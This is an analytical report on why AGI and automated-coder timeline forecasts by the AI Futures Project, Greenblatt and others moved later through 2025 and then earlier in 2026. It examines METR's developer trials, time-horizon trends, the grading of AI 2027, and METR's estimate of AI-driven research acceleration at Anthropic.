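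Changes to the model explain the shift in Lifland's views better than the shift in Kokotajlo's. Lifland attributed his move from 2033 to 2035 entirely to early results from the new model, and his earlier move from 2031 to 2033 partly to corrections of the old one. Kokotajlo had already moved about a year and a half by August 2025, well before the new model was finished, and in November he said that events were running somewhat slower than the scenario. But in December he wrote that he had moved to later dates because he was mostly following the model over his intuitions.

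Some of these "improvements" corrected errors in the April model. The group could have fixed the bug and added the missing diminishing returns before publication, without any new data. The corrected old model has a median of November 2029, which gives a rough idea of how much later the forecast would then have been. Anyone who checked the equations and the code in April 2025 could therefore have found almost half of the five-year change in the median.

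## Events of 2025 cited as reasons for later dates

Slower growth in 80% time horizons accounts for 0.6 of the five years in the December 2025 breakdown. Forecasters cited several other events of 2025 when they moved their forecasts later, but they didn't say how many years each added.

| Event or argument | Input it bears on | Revision in which a forecaster cited it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trial of AI coding tools | Present coding speedup | Lifland, AGI: 2031 to 2033, together with model corrections |
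| Weaker gains from pretraining | Size of training runs, or ability gained per order of magnitude | Kokotajlo, AGI: 2027 to 2028 |
| GPT-5 and the absence of a jump in 2025 | Growth of time horizons | Greenblatt, full automation of AI research by the start of 2029: 25% to 15% |
| Lack of continual learning | Compute requirement | None with an old and a new date |
| Progress slower than in *AI 2027* | Overall pace | Kokotajlo, AGI: end of 2029 to about 2030 |

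### METR's developer trial

Between February and June 2025, METR tested whether AI tools made experienced programmers faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks and predicted how long they would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, task by task, whether the developer could use AI. The developers finished 246 tasks averaging two hours each. When they could use AI, most chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The quantity of interest was

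*change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1*

Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. A timelines model uses the speedup, which is the time without AI divided by the time with AI. The measured speedup was 0.84x, while the developers believed it was 1.25x.

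Becker and colleagues checked 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five of them. The developers were too optimistic about AI, knew their code very well, and worked on large projects averaging over a million lines. The AI tools were also unreliable (developers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions) and lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. Several of these conditions are weaker or absent when someone writes code from scratch, and Becker and colleagues warned that AI might speed up such work substantially. Research code at an AI company is often new, so the trial is an imperfect guide to the speedup that matters for timelines.

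Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025. The AI Futures Project gives two reasons: corrections to the timelines model and the trial's finding of "downlift", meaning a speedup below 1x. The May corrections had moved the model's median 15 to 18 months later, depending on the version. If Lifland moved his own median by the same amount in response, the trial accounts for the remaining six to nine months. He may have adjusted less for the corrections, because his median already allowed for mistakes in the model, in which case the trial accounts for more.

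A delay of six to nine months is at the high end of what is reasonable for one trial of 16 people in an unusual setting. In the *AI 2027* model with its interpolation formula corrected, ten years of work at human pace take 6.5 years if AI speeds up algorithmic progress by 1.1x today and by 8.5x at the Superhuman Coder (SC) milestone. If today's speedup is 1.05x, the work takes 6.9 years, and at 1.02x it takes 7.4. A forecaster who had started at 1.1x and concluded that AI tools were nearly useless in early 2025 should therefore have moved their forecast later by less than a year.

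The trial had much less to offer on how fast the speedup would grow, which matters more. In an invented example, the part of the coding speedup above 1x doubles every ten months, and full automation of coding corresponds to 20x:

*wait = doubling time × log₂[(20 − 1) ÷ (present speedup − 1)]*

With a present speedup of 1.2x and a doubling time of ten months, the wait is 66 months. Lowering the present speedup to 1.1x adds ten months, while raising the doubling time to 15 months adds 33. METR measured one level over one period, so it could not distinguish between the two doubling times. The formula can't be applied to METR's central estimate of 0.84x, because it doubles the part of the speedup above 1x and 0.84x is below that.

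METR began a second trial in August 2025 to measure the trend (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. Both estimates probably understate the speedup, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without it, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. It concluded that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much faster.

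Later evidence has therefore overturned the slowdown as a reason for late dates, though it still stands as a finding about the tools of early 2025. The gap between believed and measured speedup has held up better, and METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than the slowdown itself. That lesson should have widened forecasters' distributions more than it moved their medians, because the speedups in their models came mostly from guesses and surveys.

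### Weaker gains from pretraining

In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his AGI median from 2027 to 2028. He said his main reason was the argument Lifland and Jurkovic were developing for their RE-Bench model, and added that the pretraining slowdown had probably shaped his intuitions and made the argument convincing. (Pretraining is the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) The one-year move can't be divided between the argument and the slowdown.

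Outsiders had to infer the slowdown because AI companies no longer publish how much computation they use. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged it likely that OpenAI had built GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 on the same pretrained model. Their best guess was that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but they stressed how uncertain this was.

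These observations could be evidence about either of two inputs. Companies might have stopped enlarging their pretraining runs because they had a better use for the chips, in which case the runs could start growing again later. Or each tenfold increase in pretraining might have started to add less ability than before, which would raise the compute needed for every later milestone. Greenblatt leaned towards the second explanation in August 2025. He took OpenAI's decision not to build GPT-5 on a much better pretrained model as some evidence that the company expected little benefit from such a model.

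By April 2026, in the Redwood Research post that announced his shorter timelines, he instead predicted that training computation would increase greatly during 2026, probably mostly for pretraining, and that the returns would be large. This forecast doesn't show that the returns came. But overall progress did not slow down while pretraining was weak, so the weakness in pretraining should have moved dates for coding automation very little.

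Slow pretraining progress was a stronger reason to push back later milestones than earlier ones. Greenblatt thinks AI systems get their judgement mostly from pretraining, except where they have had a lot of specialised practice, and that pretraining has improved two to three times more slowly than AI overall. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) needs good judgement to choose and interpret experiments, so slow pretraining progress would delay a SAR more than an Automated Coder (AC).

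### GPT-5 and Greenblatt's update

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Greenblatt updated his timelines on the 20th in a post that also appeared on the Redwood Research blog. He had thought it plausible that AI would by then succeed half the time at tasks that take people eight hours. GPT-5 fell well short of that, and no other 2025 model had made a very large jump either.

He estimated that 50% time horizons had doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. He moved to later dates even though progress had sped up, because he had given substantial weight to an even greater acceleration. A revision depends on the difference between the observation and the forecast, as in the New York Fed's formula. A forecaster who had expected doublings every 210 days should have moved to earlier dates on the same data.

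Greenblatt also suspected that the acceleration was a single bump from OpenAI's o3 model, with ordinary progress since. He expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years, which would bring a 50% horizon of two weeks around the start of 2028. Full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 then required several unlikely steps:

- AI would probably have to complete month-long tasks at 80% reliability by the start of 2028. This would take a doubling every 96 days, and he gave it a chance of about 25%.
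- Going from there to full automation of research engineering would probably take more than a year. His median was around two years.
- Going from research engineering to all of AI research might take another three to 18 months.

He lowered his probability for the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%, and his probability for the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. His new figures rise by 30 percentage points over those four years, and at that rate they would reach 50% about eight months into 2033. His median therefore moved by well under a year, while his chance of a very early date fell by two fifths. This pattern is sensible for evidence against a sudden jump, because one year without a jump is only weak evidence about the 2030s.

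Kokotajlo agreed with the direction of the update and moved his own AGI median to the end of 2029. He gave about a 35% chance that superexponential growth would make doublings average twice as fast as Greenblatt's 170-day trend before AI could do month-long tasks at 80% reliability. Greenblatt gave this a 10 or 15% chance. They also disagreed about how long it would take to get from such tasks to automated research engineering.

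One reader of the Redwood Research post asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into a single model, since OpenAI might have aimed for one that was cheap to run and good enough to match its competitors. In that case, GPT-5 was better evidence of the company's pricing than of the limits of its technology. The objection looks stronger in hindsight. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 both exceeded Greenblatt's expectations, and Opus 4.6 exceeded them again in early 2026. Ajeya Cotra reports METR's time-horizon estimates for the two Claude models as about five and 12 hours. Those estimates put the arrival of an eight-hour horizon roughly six months after the date Greenblatt had considered possible.

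Later evidence has overturned this reason for later dates. In April 2026 Greenblatt raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%, which is above the 25% he had given before GPT-5 for full automation by the start of 2029. He also revised his estimate of the 2025 doubling time to about 107 days, from the 135 days he had calculated the previous August.

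Greenblatt also identified a separate error. He had expected AI systems' 50% horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas to be about four times their horizon on METR's tasks. By 2026 the ratio seemed to be around 20, and he considered more than 100 plausible. An AI can write its own tests for such software tasks and keep correcting its mistakes, so a poor decision rarely ruins the project. Most AI research is harder to check, which is one reason he did not raise his probability further.

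### Whether the fast trend was temporary

Forecasters moved their dates later even though the models of 2024 and 2025 were evidence for earlier ones. Time horizons had doubled roughly every four months since 2024, compared with about seven months over the longer run. In December 2025 Kokotajlo offered an explanation that made this trend less alarming. He said companies had begun expanding reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, in 2024 and could not keep expanding it at the same rate.

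If RL uses 1% of a company's training computation, making it ten times larger increases the total by only 9%. Once RL uses half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. RL can then grow only about as fast as the whole training budget, so Kokotajlo expected progress to return towards its long-run average.

He preferred this explanation to a superexponential trend because other benchmarks had sped up too, and nobody had a theory that those should be superexponential. According to the AI Futures Project, he still thought it plausible, though not likely, that the acceleration was the first sign of horizons growing towards infinity. The choice of explanation mattered a great deal for his date, because the faster doubling had made it four years earlier when he tested an exponential trend.

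The expected slowdown did not come. The AI Futures Project explained that Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their doubling times in April 2026 because new models had stayed on the fast trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November METR estimated Anthropic's progress since October 2025 to be about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The earlier period largely coincides with the RL boom, so progress had accelerated beyond a rate that Kokotajlo had expected to fall. His forecast of the next year's pace was wrong, but his argument about RL's share of the budget may still be right, since faster research or larger pretraining runs could have compensated.

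### Continual learning

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, so it doesn't keep learning from experience as a person in a new job does. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that this would keep AI from replacing most human workers for years, however well it did on tests. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar argument on Patel's podcast in October and expected useful agents to take about a decade. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that had contributed to the *AI 2027* timelines forecast, cited Karpathy's interview in support of slower progress. But in April it had predicted that an SC would take about three times as long as the other contributors thought, so the interview supported a view it already held.

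In a compute-based model, this argument raises the compute requirement or lowers the chance that existing methods are enough. Cotra largely dropped a similar requirement, for efficient learning, in 2022. Restoring it would add about 2.5 orders of magnitude to the compute requirement, or about two and a half years if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year. A forecaster who newly accepts the argument in full should move their date later by roughly that much. One who had already considered it should have barely changed their forecast, because the limitation it rests on was well known before 2025.

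In December 2025 Kokotajlo named continual learning and data efficiency as the two most plausible limits of current methods, and said he wouldn't be that surprised if AI had covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level. But he wasn't sure that automating AI research required overcoming either limit. He suggested that a company could train its models on the experience of all its deployed agents, update their parameters regularly, and let them keep notes in very large file systems. If this sped up research dramatically, researchers would soon solve the remaining problems.

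The faster progress at Anthropic in 2026 supports Kokotajlo on this last point, because AI research sped up even though AI systems may not have learned to learn as people do. Patel's claim about other jobs could still hold, so the argument remains a reason for late dates if the milestone covers the whole economy, but it is a much weaker reason for a late AC date.

### Grading *AI 2027*

In November 2025, Kokotajlo gave his median as around 2030. Events had fallen behind *AI 2027* by then, but how far depends on the measure. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment from autumn 2025, found that nearly everything the scenario had predicted for August had happened by the end of September, and described this as a delay of about one month. The scenario had come out at the start of April, so five months of predicted progress had taken six. That is 83% of the scenario's pace, and the delay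 would keep growing if the pace stayed the same.

Lifland and Kokotajlo used this second measure when they graded the scenario's predictions in February 2026. In its simplest form it is

*pace = time the scenario took to reach a value ÷ time reality took to reach it*

OpenAI, for example, was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario predicted that its leading company would reach $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, so two months of predicted growth took six, about 0.33 times the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue exceeded the prediction, at about $20 billion a year compared with $18 billion. The largest early miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

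Lifland and Kokotajlo's overall figure was about 65%. They first averaged the predictions within categories such as compute, benchmarks and revenue, and then combined the categories, which gave results from 58% to 66%. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The AI Futures Project preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, and its authors were less uncertain about compute than about what a given amount of it would achieve. That is a fair reason, but the choice makes a difference of months. If the pace stays constant, the scenario's dates stretch as follows:

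*new date = April 2025 + (scenario date − April 2025) ÷ pace*

In the scenario, the rapid advance from automated coding to superintelligence starts at the beginning of 2027, 21 months after publication.

| How the graders combined the predictions | Pace | New start of the rapid advance |
|---|---|---|
| By category, lowest result | 0.58x | April 2028 |
| Published overall figure, February 2026 | 0.65x | December 2027 |
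| Mean of all predictions | 0.75x | August 2027 |
| Median of all predictions | 0.84x | May 2027 |
| Range published in August 2026 | 0.7–0.9x | March to October 2027 |

The score also depends on which prediction is used. METR's 80% time horizons were growing at 1.04x the pace of a typical April 2025 model run that reached an SC in March 2027, and at 0.66x the pace shown in the group's original graph, which contained an error.

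METR's developer trial also lowered the score. The scenario overestimated the research speedup of early 2025 because it was written before the trial. The AI Futures Project later revised that estimate, and then put the speedup of late 2025 about where the scenario had placed early 2025. In a comment, it accepted that this arguably made the grade too harsh. One of the graders said in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that the very low score for research speedup came mostly from a changed view of how large the speedup was, not how fast it was growing. A forecaster who moved to later dates because of the trial, and again because of the 65% figure, would have counted part of the evidence twice.

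A note added to the grading in July 2026 raised the overall figure to about 75%, and in August the group published a range of roughly 70 to 90%. New data explain only part of this rise. For the August figure, the group also dropped the old predictions about late-2025 compute and mid-2025 benchmarks, including the miss on SWE-bench Verified. It began grading the research speedup from public models separately from the speedup inside companies.

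Even the original 65% was a poor reason for a later median, because the authors' medians were already later than the scenario. Lifland's April 2025 median for a superhuman coder was 2030. Reaching that milestone in mid-2030, instead of March 2027 as in the scenario, would require only 37% of the scenario's pace. Lifland expected progress to slow in later years, which explains part of the difference between 37% and 65%. The graders put the start of the rapid advance in mid-2028 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff. That was still earlier than Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation at the time. In August 2026 Kokotajlo used the grading to adjust his forecast for an automated coder, which moved his date one month earlier.

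## The return to earlier dates in 2026

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier three times in 2026. In April the forecasters put new values into their December model. In August they added new ways of setting the compute requirement, which made little difference to the dates. In November they moved their dates much further in response to an outside estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic.

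### April: a shorter doubling time and a lower requirement

Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder (AC) moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both used shorter doubling times (4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, down from 5.5), and Kokotajlo lowered his horizon requirement from three years to one. The AI Futures Project also cited version 1.1 of METR's time-horizon data and results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

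The new data and models are mostly evidence for the shorter doubling times, so an attribution shouldn't assign them a separate share of the years by which forecasts moved. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the new data, estimates a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models.

That leaves two inputs for Kokotajlo: a lower horizon requirement and faster doubling. On a simple exponential, cutting the requirement to a third removes log₂(3), or about 1.6, doublings, which saves 8.7 months at the old doubling time and 6.3 at the new one. The saving from faster doubling depends on how many doublings remain. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes in August 2025. If that doubled every five months, it would have reached about an hour by February 2026. From one hour, it takes 12.6 doublings to reach a horizon of three working years and 11 to reach one working year. The table gives the wait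 in months for an exponential and for a curve on which each doubling takes 8% less time than the last, which is the median rate in the December model.

| Curve and first doubling | Three years required | One year required |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 5.5 months | 69 | 60 |
| Exponential, 4 months | 50 | 44 |
| Superexponential, 5.5 months | 45 | 41 |
| Superexponential, 4 months | 32 | 30 |

On the exponential curve, the Shapley value attributes 17.6 months of the shift to the doubling time and 7.5 to the lower requirement. The total, 25 months, is well above the published change of about a year and a half. On the superexponential curve, the shares are 11.7 and 2.9 months. The lower requirement moves the date much less on this curve because it removes the last doublings, which are the shortest.

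If the superexponential waits start in February 2026, they end in October 2029 and August 2028, close to Kokotajlo's published medians. The match is partly luck, because horizons in the full model grow with effective compute rather than with time. AI's help with research therefore makes the date earlier, and slower growth in computing power makes it later. On either curve, though, most of his revision comes from the doubling time.

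Lifland shortened only the doubling time, which cuts the time to reach any point on these curves by 18%. His old median was about six years away, so this change accounts for around 13 months of his roughly 18-month revision. The longer horizons of the new models may explain some of the rest. The group also mentioned rapid revenue growth from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and continued predictions of early automation from researchers at AI companies, but it didn't connect either to an input.

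The doubling time is also the better measured of the two inputs. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, and a 10% change would move Kokotajlo's new forecast date by about three months. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

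Other measures also suggest faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of AI ability and compared how well they predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models. This supports a shorter doubling time but doesn't show that AI was speeding up research. Todd thought in spring 2026 that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*).

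### August: coding speedup and revenue

The August update let the forecasters set the compute requirement for an AC in two new ways, so that they no longer depended only on a guess about its time horizon. This was a structural change, but it moved the medians by only about half a year. Lifland and colleagues gave these dates:

| Forecaster | 10% chance of AC | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
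| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The first new method extrapolates the coding speedup, assuming that the part above 1x grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present speedup of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a speedup of 20x at the AC. The part above 1x has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months from mid-August 2026. This puts the AC in May 2028.

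His estimate of 2x was a compromise between sources that disagreed widely. This table shows the date each source's estimate would give with his other two inputs unchanged.

| Source | Present speedup | Months to AC | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's second developer trial, new recruits | 1.04x | 44 | April 2030 |
| METR's second developer trial, original developers | 1.2x | 33 | May 2029 |
| Greenblatt's private estimate | 1.7x | 24 | August 2028 |
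| Kokotajlo's median | 2x | 21 | May 2028 |
| Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | 4x | 13 | September 2027 |

Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as roughly a lower bound, because METR's second trial probably understated the speedup. Greenblatt's figure covers all the labour in AI research, so his estimate for coding alone would presumably be higher. The survey's 4x is the geometric mean of Anthropic employees' estimates, and participants in METR's first trial had badly overestimated their own speedup. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

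The doubling time came largely from the same kind of survey. Employees reported 1.25x for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 4x for Claude Mythos Preview seven months later. The part above 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or one about every two months. Mythos was above Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for this lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

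The group argued that employees' optimism would distort this trend only if that optimism had grown. This is true if employees always exaggerate the part of their estimates above 1x by the same proportion. But the two surveys also differed in method. The first reported the median answer from a group chosen among the heaviest users of Claude Code, according to the notes to the AI Futures Project's update, while the second reported a geometric mean.

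A separate survey suggests slower growth. Respondents told METR (2026) that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. The first two figures imply that the gain above 1x doubled in about seven months. With that doubling time, Kokotajlo's calculation would put the AC around the start of 2029. The respondents' forecast for 2027 implies a doubling time of 20 months, which would put the AC in the 2030s. However, these figures are for value rather than speed, and respondents reported a median speedup of 3x.

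The speedup at AC matters less than either of the other inputs. Using the full model's figure of 32x instead of 20x adds only three and a half months. This low sensitivity to the speedup is the method's main advantage over time horizons.

The second new method uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The group compared revenue with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI. Each forecaster guessed how much a company would earn when it first had an AC. They expected revenue growth to slow from tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to its customers.

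All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, so adding two of them hardly moved his median. He took the agreement as a reason to be slightly more confident. It is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be, because the methods share the model's projections of effective compute and one person chose all the inputs. The group said it had tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, except that Lifland had seen the simple speedup model's output before setting his.

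Kokotajlo's final median was six months earlier than the simple calculation's result of May 2028. In the full model, the part of the speedup above 1x doubles faster as full automation approaches, and AI also accelerates the growth of effective compute. The group also corrected an error that had made the forecast too early. Its code had assumed that humans alone would achieve the present rate of progress, which was no longer true.

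### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Three months later, the forecasters had an outside estimate of how much AI progress had sped up. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out whether its progress had accelerated and how much of the acceleration came from AI. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but didn't test those models themselves. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

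The estimate of roughly doubled progress, with 1.3x and 3x also plausible, was the view of most of the team and covers only well-specified tasks. The public evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR compared the slope of the scores before and after October 2025:

*acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before*

The recent slope is about 29 points a year. The main estimate is that this is 1.9 times the earlier slope, which implies an earlier slope of about 15 points a year. Other ways of analysing the scores give different estimates.

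| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9x |
| Its 95% confidence interval | 1.5–2.8x |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1–2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |

The confidence interval accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the wider range comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The interval therefore makes the estimate look more precise than it is. METR suggested that the figure may be lower with all developers included because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

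Unreleased models had a large effect on the result. Mowshowitz notes that the newest internal models raised Anthropic's estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. Those models also made a lasting change in the trend more plausible than a single jump when Mythos arrived. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a combination of the two, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, matched the data quite well. In that case, a forecaster who extends the 1.9x slope would be treating part of a one-time gain as if it would recur every year.

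The benchmarks are also running out of questions that are hard for the models. Two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's employees did not agree on AI's share. One said that implementing an idea used to take a day or two, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff estimated an average speedup of 12x in their own work, which METR treated as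 very loose evidence.

Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could help other developers accelerate. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

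Anthropic's own numbers were similar. In a public document in August, it had said that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR considered it plausible in a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July. METR was also working from Anthropic's data, so this agreement isn't independent confirmation.

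### From METR's estimate to a 2027 forecast

Five days after the assessment came out, Lifland and colleagues published the November update. They converted METR's two numbers into a 1.7x speedup of overall progress from AI alone. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives about that figure:

*speedup from AI = acceleration^(AI's share) = 2^0.8 = 1.74*

Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is a far larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Under the rough conversions that gave 1.4x for Anthropic in mid-2026, it requires software research to be 2.4 times as fast and researchers to be about five times as productive, if computing power stays on its old trend.

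Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, the August model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup of at least 1.7x by November. But the size of the surprise depends on METR's central figures. With the same 80% share, a 1.3x acceleration would mean a speedup from AI of only 1.23x, and a 2x acceleration with a 50% share would mean 1.41x.

The forecasters kept the August distributions and discarded every simulated run that did not match METR's estimate, rather than choosing new input values to fit the result. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in the remaining runs was February 2027. They also tried several simpler methods.

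| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only runs that match 1.7x | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in research speedup per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on the automation of research tasks | late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, if software alone can sustain accelerating progress | 2027 |
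| Extending the speedup that employees report | mid-2028 |

Research taste is skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. The two dates for it depend on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The methods give dates more than a year apart, so the choice of method matters about as much as many of the revisions in this report's main table.

The earliest date is also the most fragile, because its filter removes almost all the runs and the result then depends on the extreme ends of the input distributions, which forecasters usually consider least carefully. In the median remaining run, AI had already matched a typical human researcher's taste by September 2026. When the group also required a speedup of 1.2x in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later. Going from 1.2x in May to 1.7x in November means that the excess over 1x doubled about every 3.3 months, and many runs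 that matched only the November figure must have been growing even faster.

Filtering also changes many inputs together, so the revision is hard to divide among them. The group could show which inputs moved by publishing each one's distribution before and after the filter. It looked for the cause of the model's error, considering different input values and equations, but reached no strong conclusion.

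In the update, all the forecasters now expected a SAR to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They named METR's assessment as the largest of many influences. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029, so his median moved at least a year earlier. Lifland's must have moved at least two years earlier, because his August median for an AC was January 2030 and a SAR must also be an AC. The same evidence moved Lifland's forecast further because his old one was later.

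### Computing power as a rival explanation

The main objection to the November update concerns the 80%. METR had ruled out faster growth in computation for training, but not for experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that Anthropic almost certainly increased its experimental computation faster than before, since a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more computing power. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer.

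In Greenblatt's model of research, if experimental compute were at twice its trend level, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any help from AI. On a logarithmic scale, that is almost a third of a doubling. A later post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), assumes that Anthropic increased its experimental compute in proportion to AI's contribution to labour. AI's share of the acceleration then falls below 50%. Greenblatt's rule uses exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, so if both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

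Whether that extra compute should count as part of AI's contribution depends on whether the aim is to explain the past or to forecast. If Anthropic bought the compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI there would have been neither the compute nor the gain from it, and METR's 80% could be right as an account of the past. But forecasters have to project each input separately, because a company can raise its share of the world's chips for only so long, while better AI may keep raising research productivity. If compute caused half of the acceleration, extending the recent trend through 2027 requires another large increase in compute.

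Tadepalli also doubts that AI could have multiplied researchers' productivity by as much as METR's estimate seems to require. In his earlier explainer, he had needed a 7x speedup of each researcher's work to get about 1.6x for overall progress. He calculates that a company with such a speedup would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its experimental compute, than give up its AI. The first figure follows if research speed grows with the square root of the number of people, since 49 times as many people would then be needed to work seven times as fast. The second follows from Greenblatt's exponents:

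*compute worth as much as the speedup = 7^(0.55 ÷ 0.45) = 10.8 times as much*

OpenAI had put a similar choice to its own researchers. The median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same reasoning, both answers imply a speedup of about 1.3x, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. This is good evidence against taking the 12x from Anthropic's polls literally, but weaker evidence against METR's estimate, because GPT-5.2 was already a useful research tool and the survey covered a different company. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat larger than the survey implies.

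He also cites Google DeepMind, whose Gemini 4 models caught up with the leaders in the autumn of 2026. Many people had assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic would stay ahead by using stronger internal models for research. If AI's help with research were already decisive, Google should have found it harder to catch up. He accepts that Google may still be behind on unreleased models.

His remaining objection applies to later milestones. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and its assessment concerned the automation of AI research. People with late dates often accept that AI may automate its own research soon, but expect progress in other fields to be delayed by the need to collect data in those fields. The assessment gives them no reason to change their minds, so it is much better evidence for an early SAR than for the update's 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before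 2028.

### How far other forecasters moved

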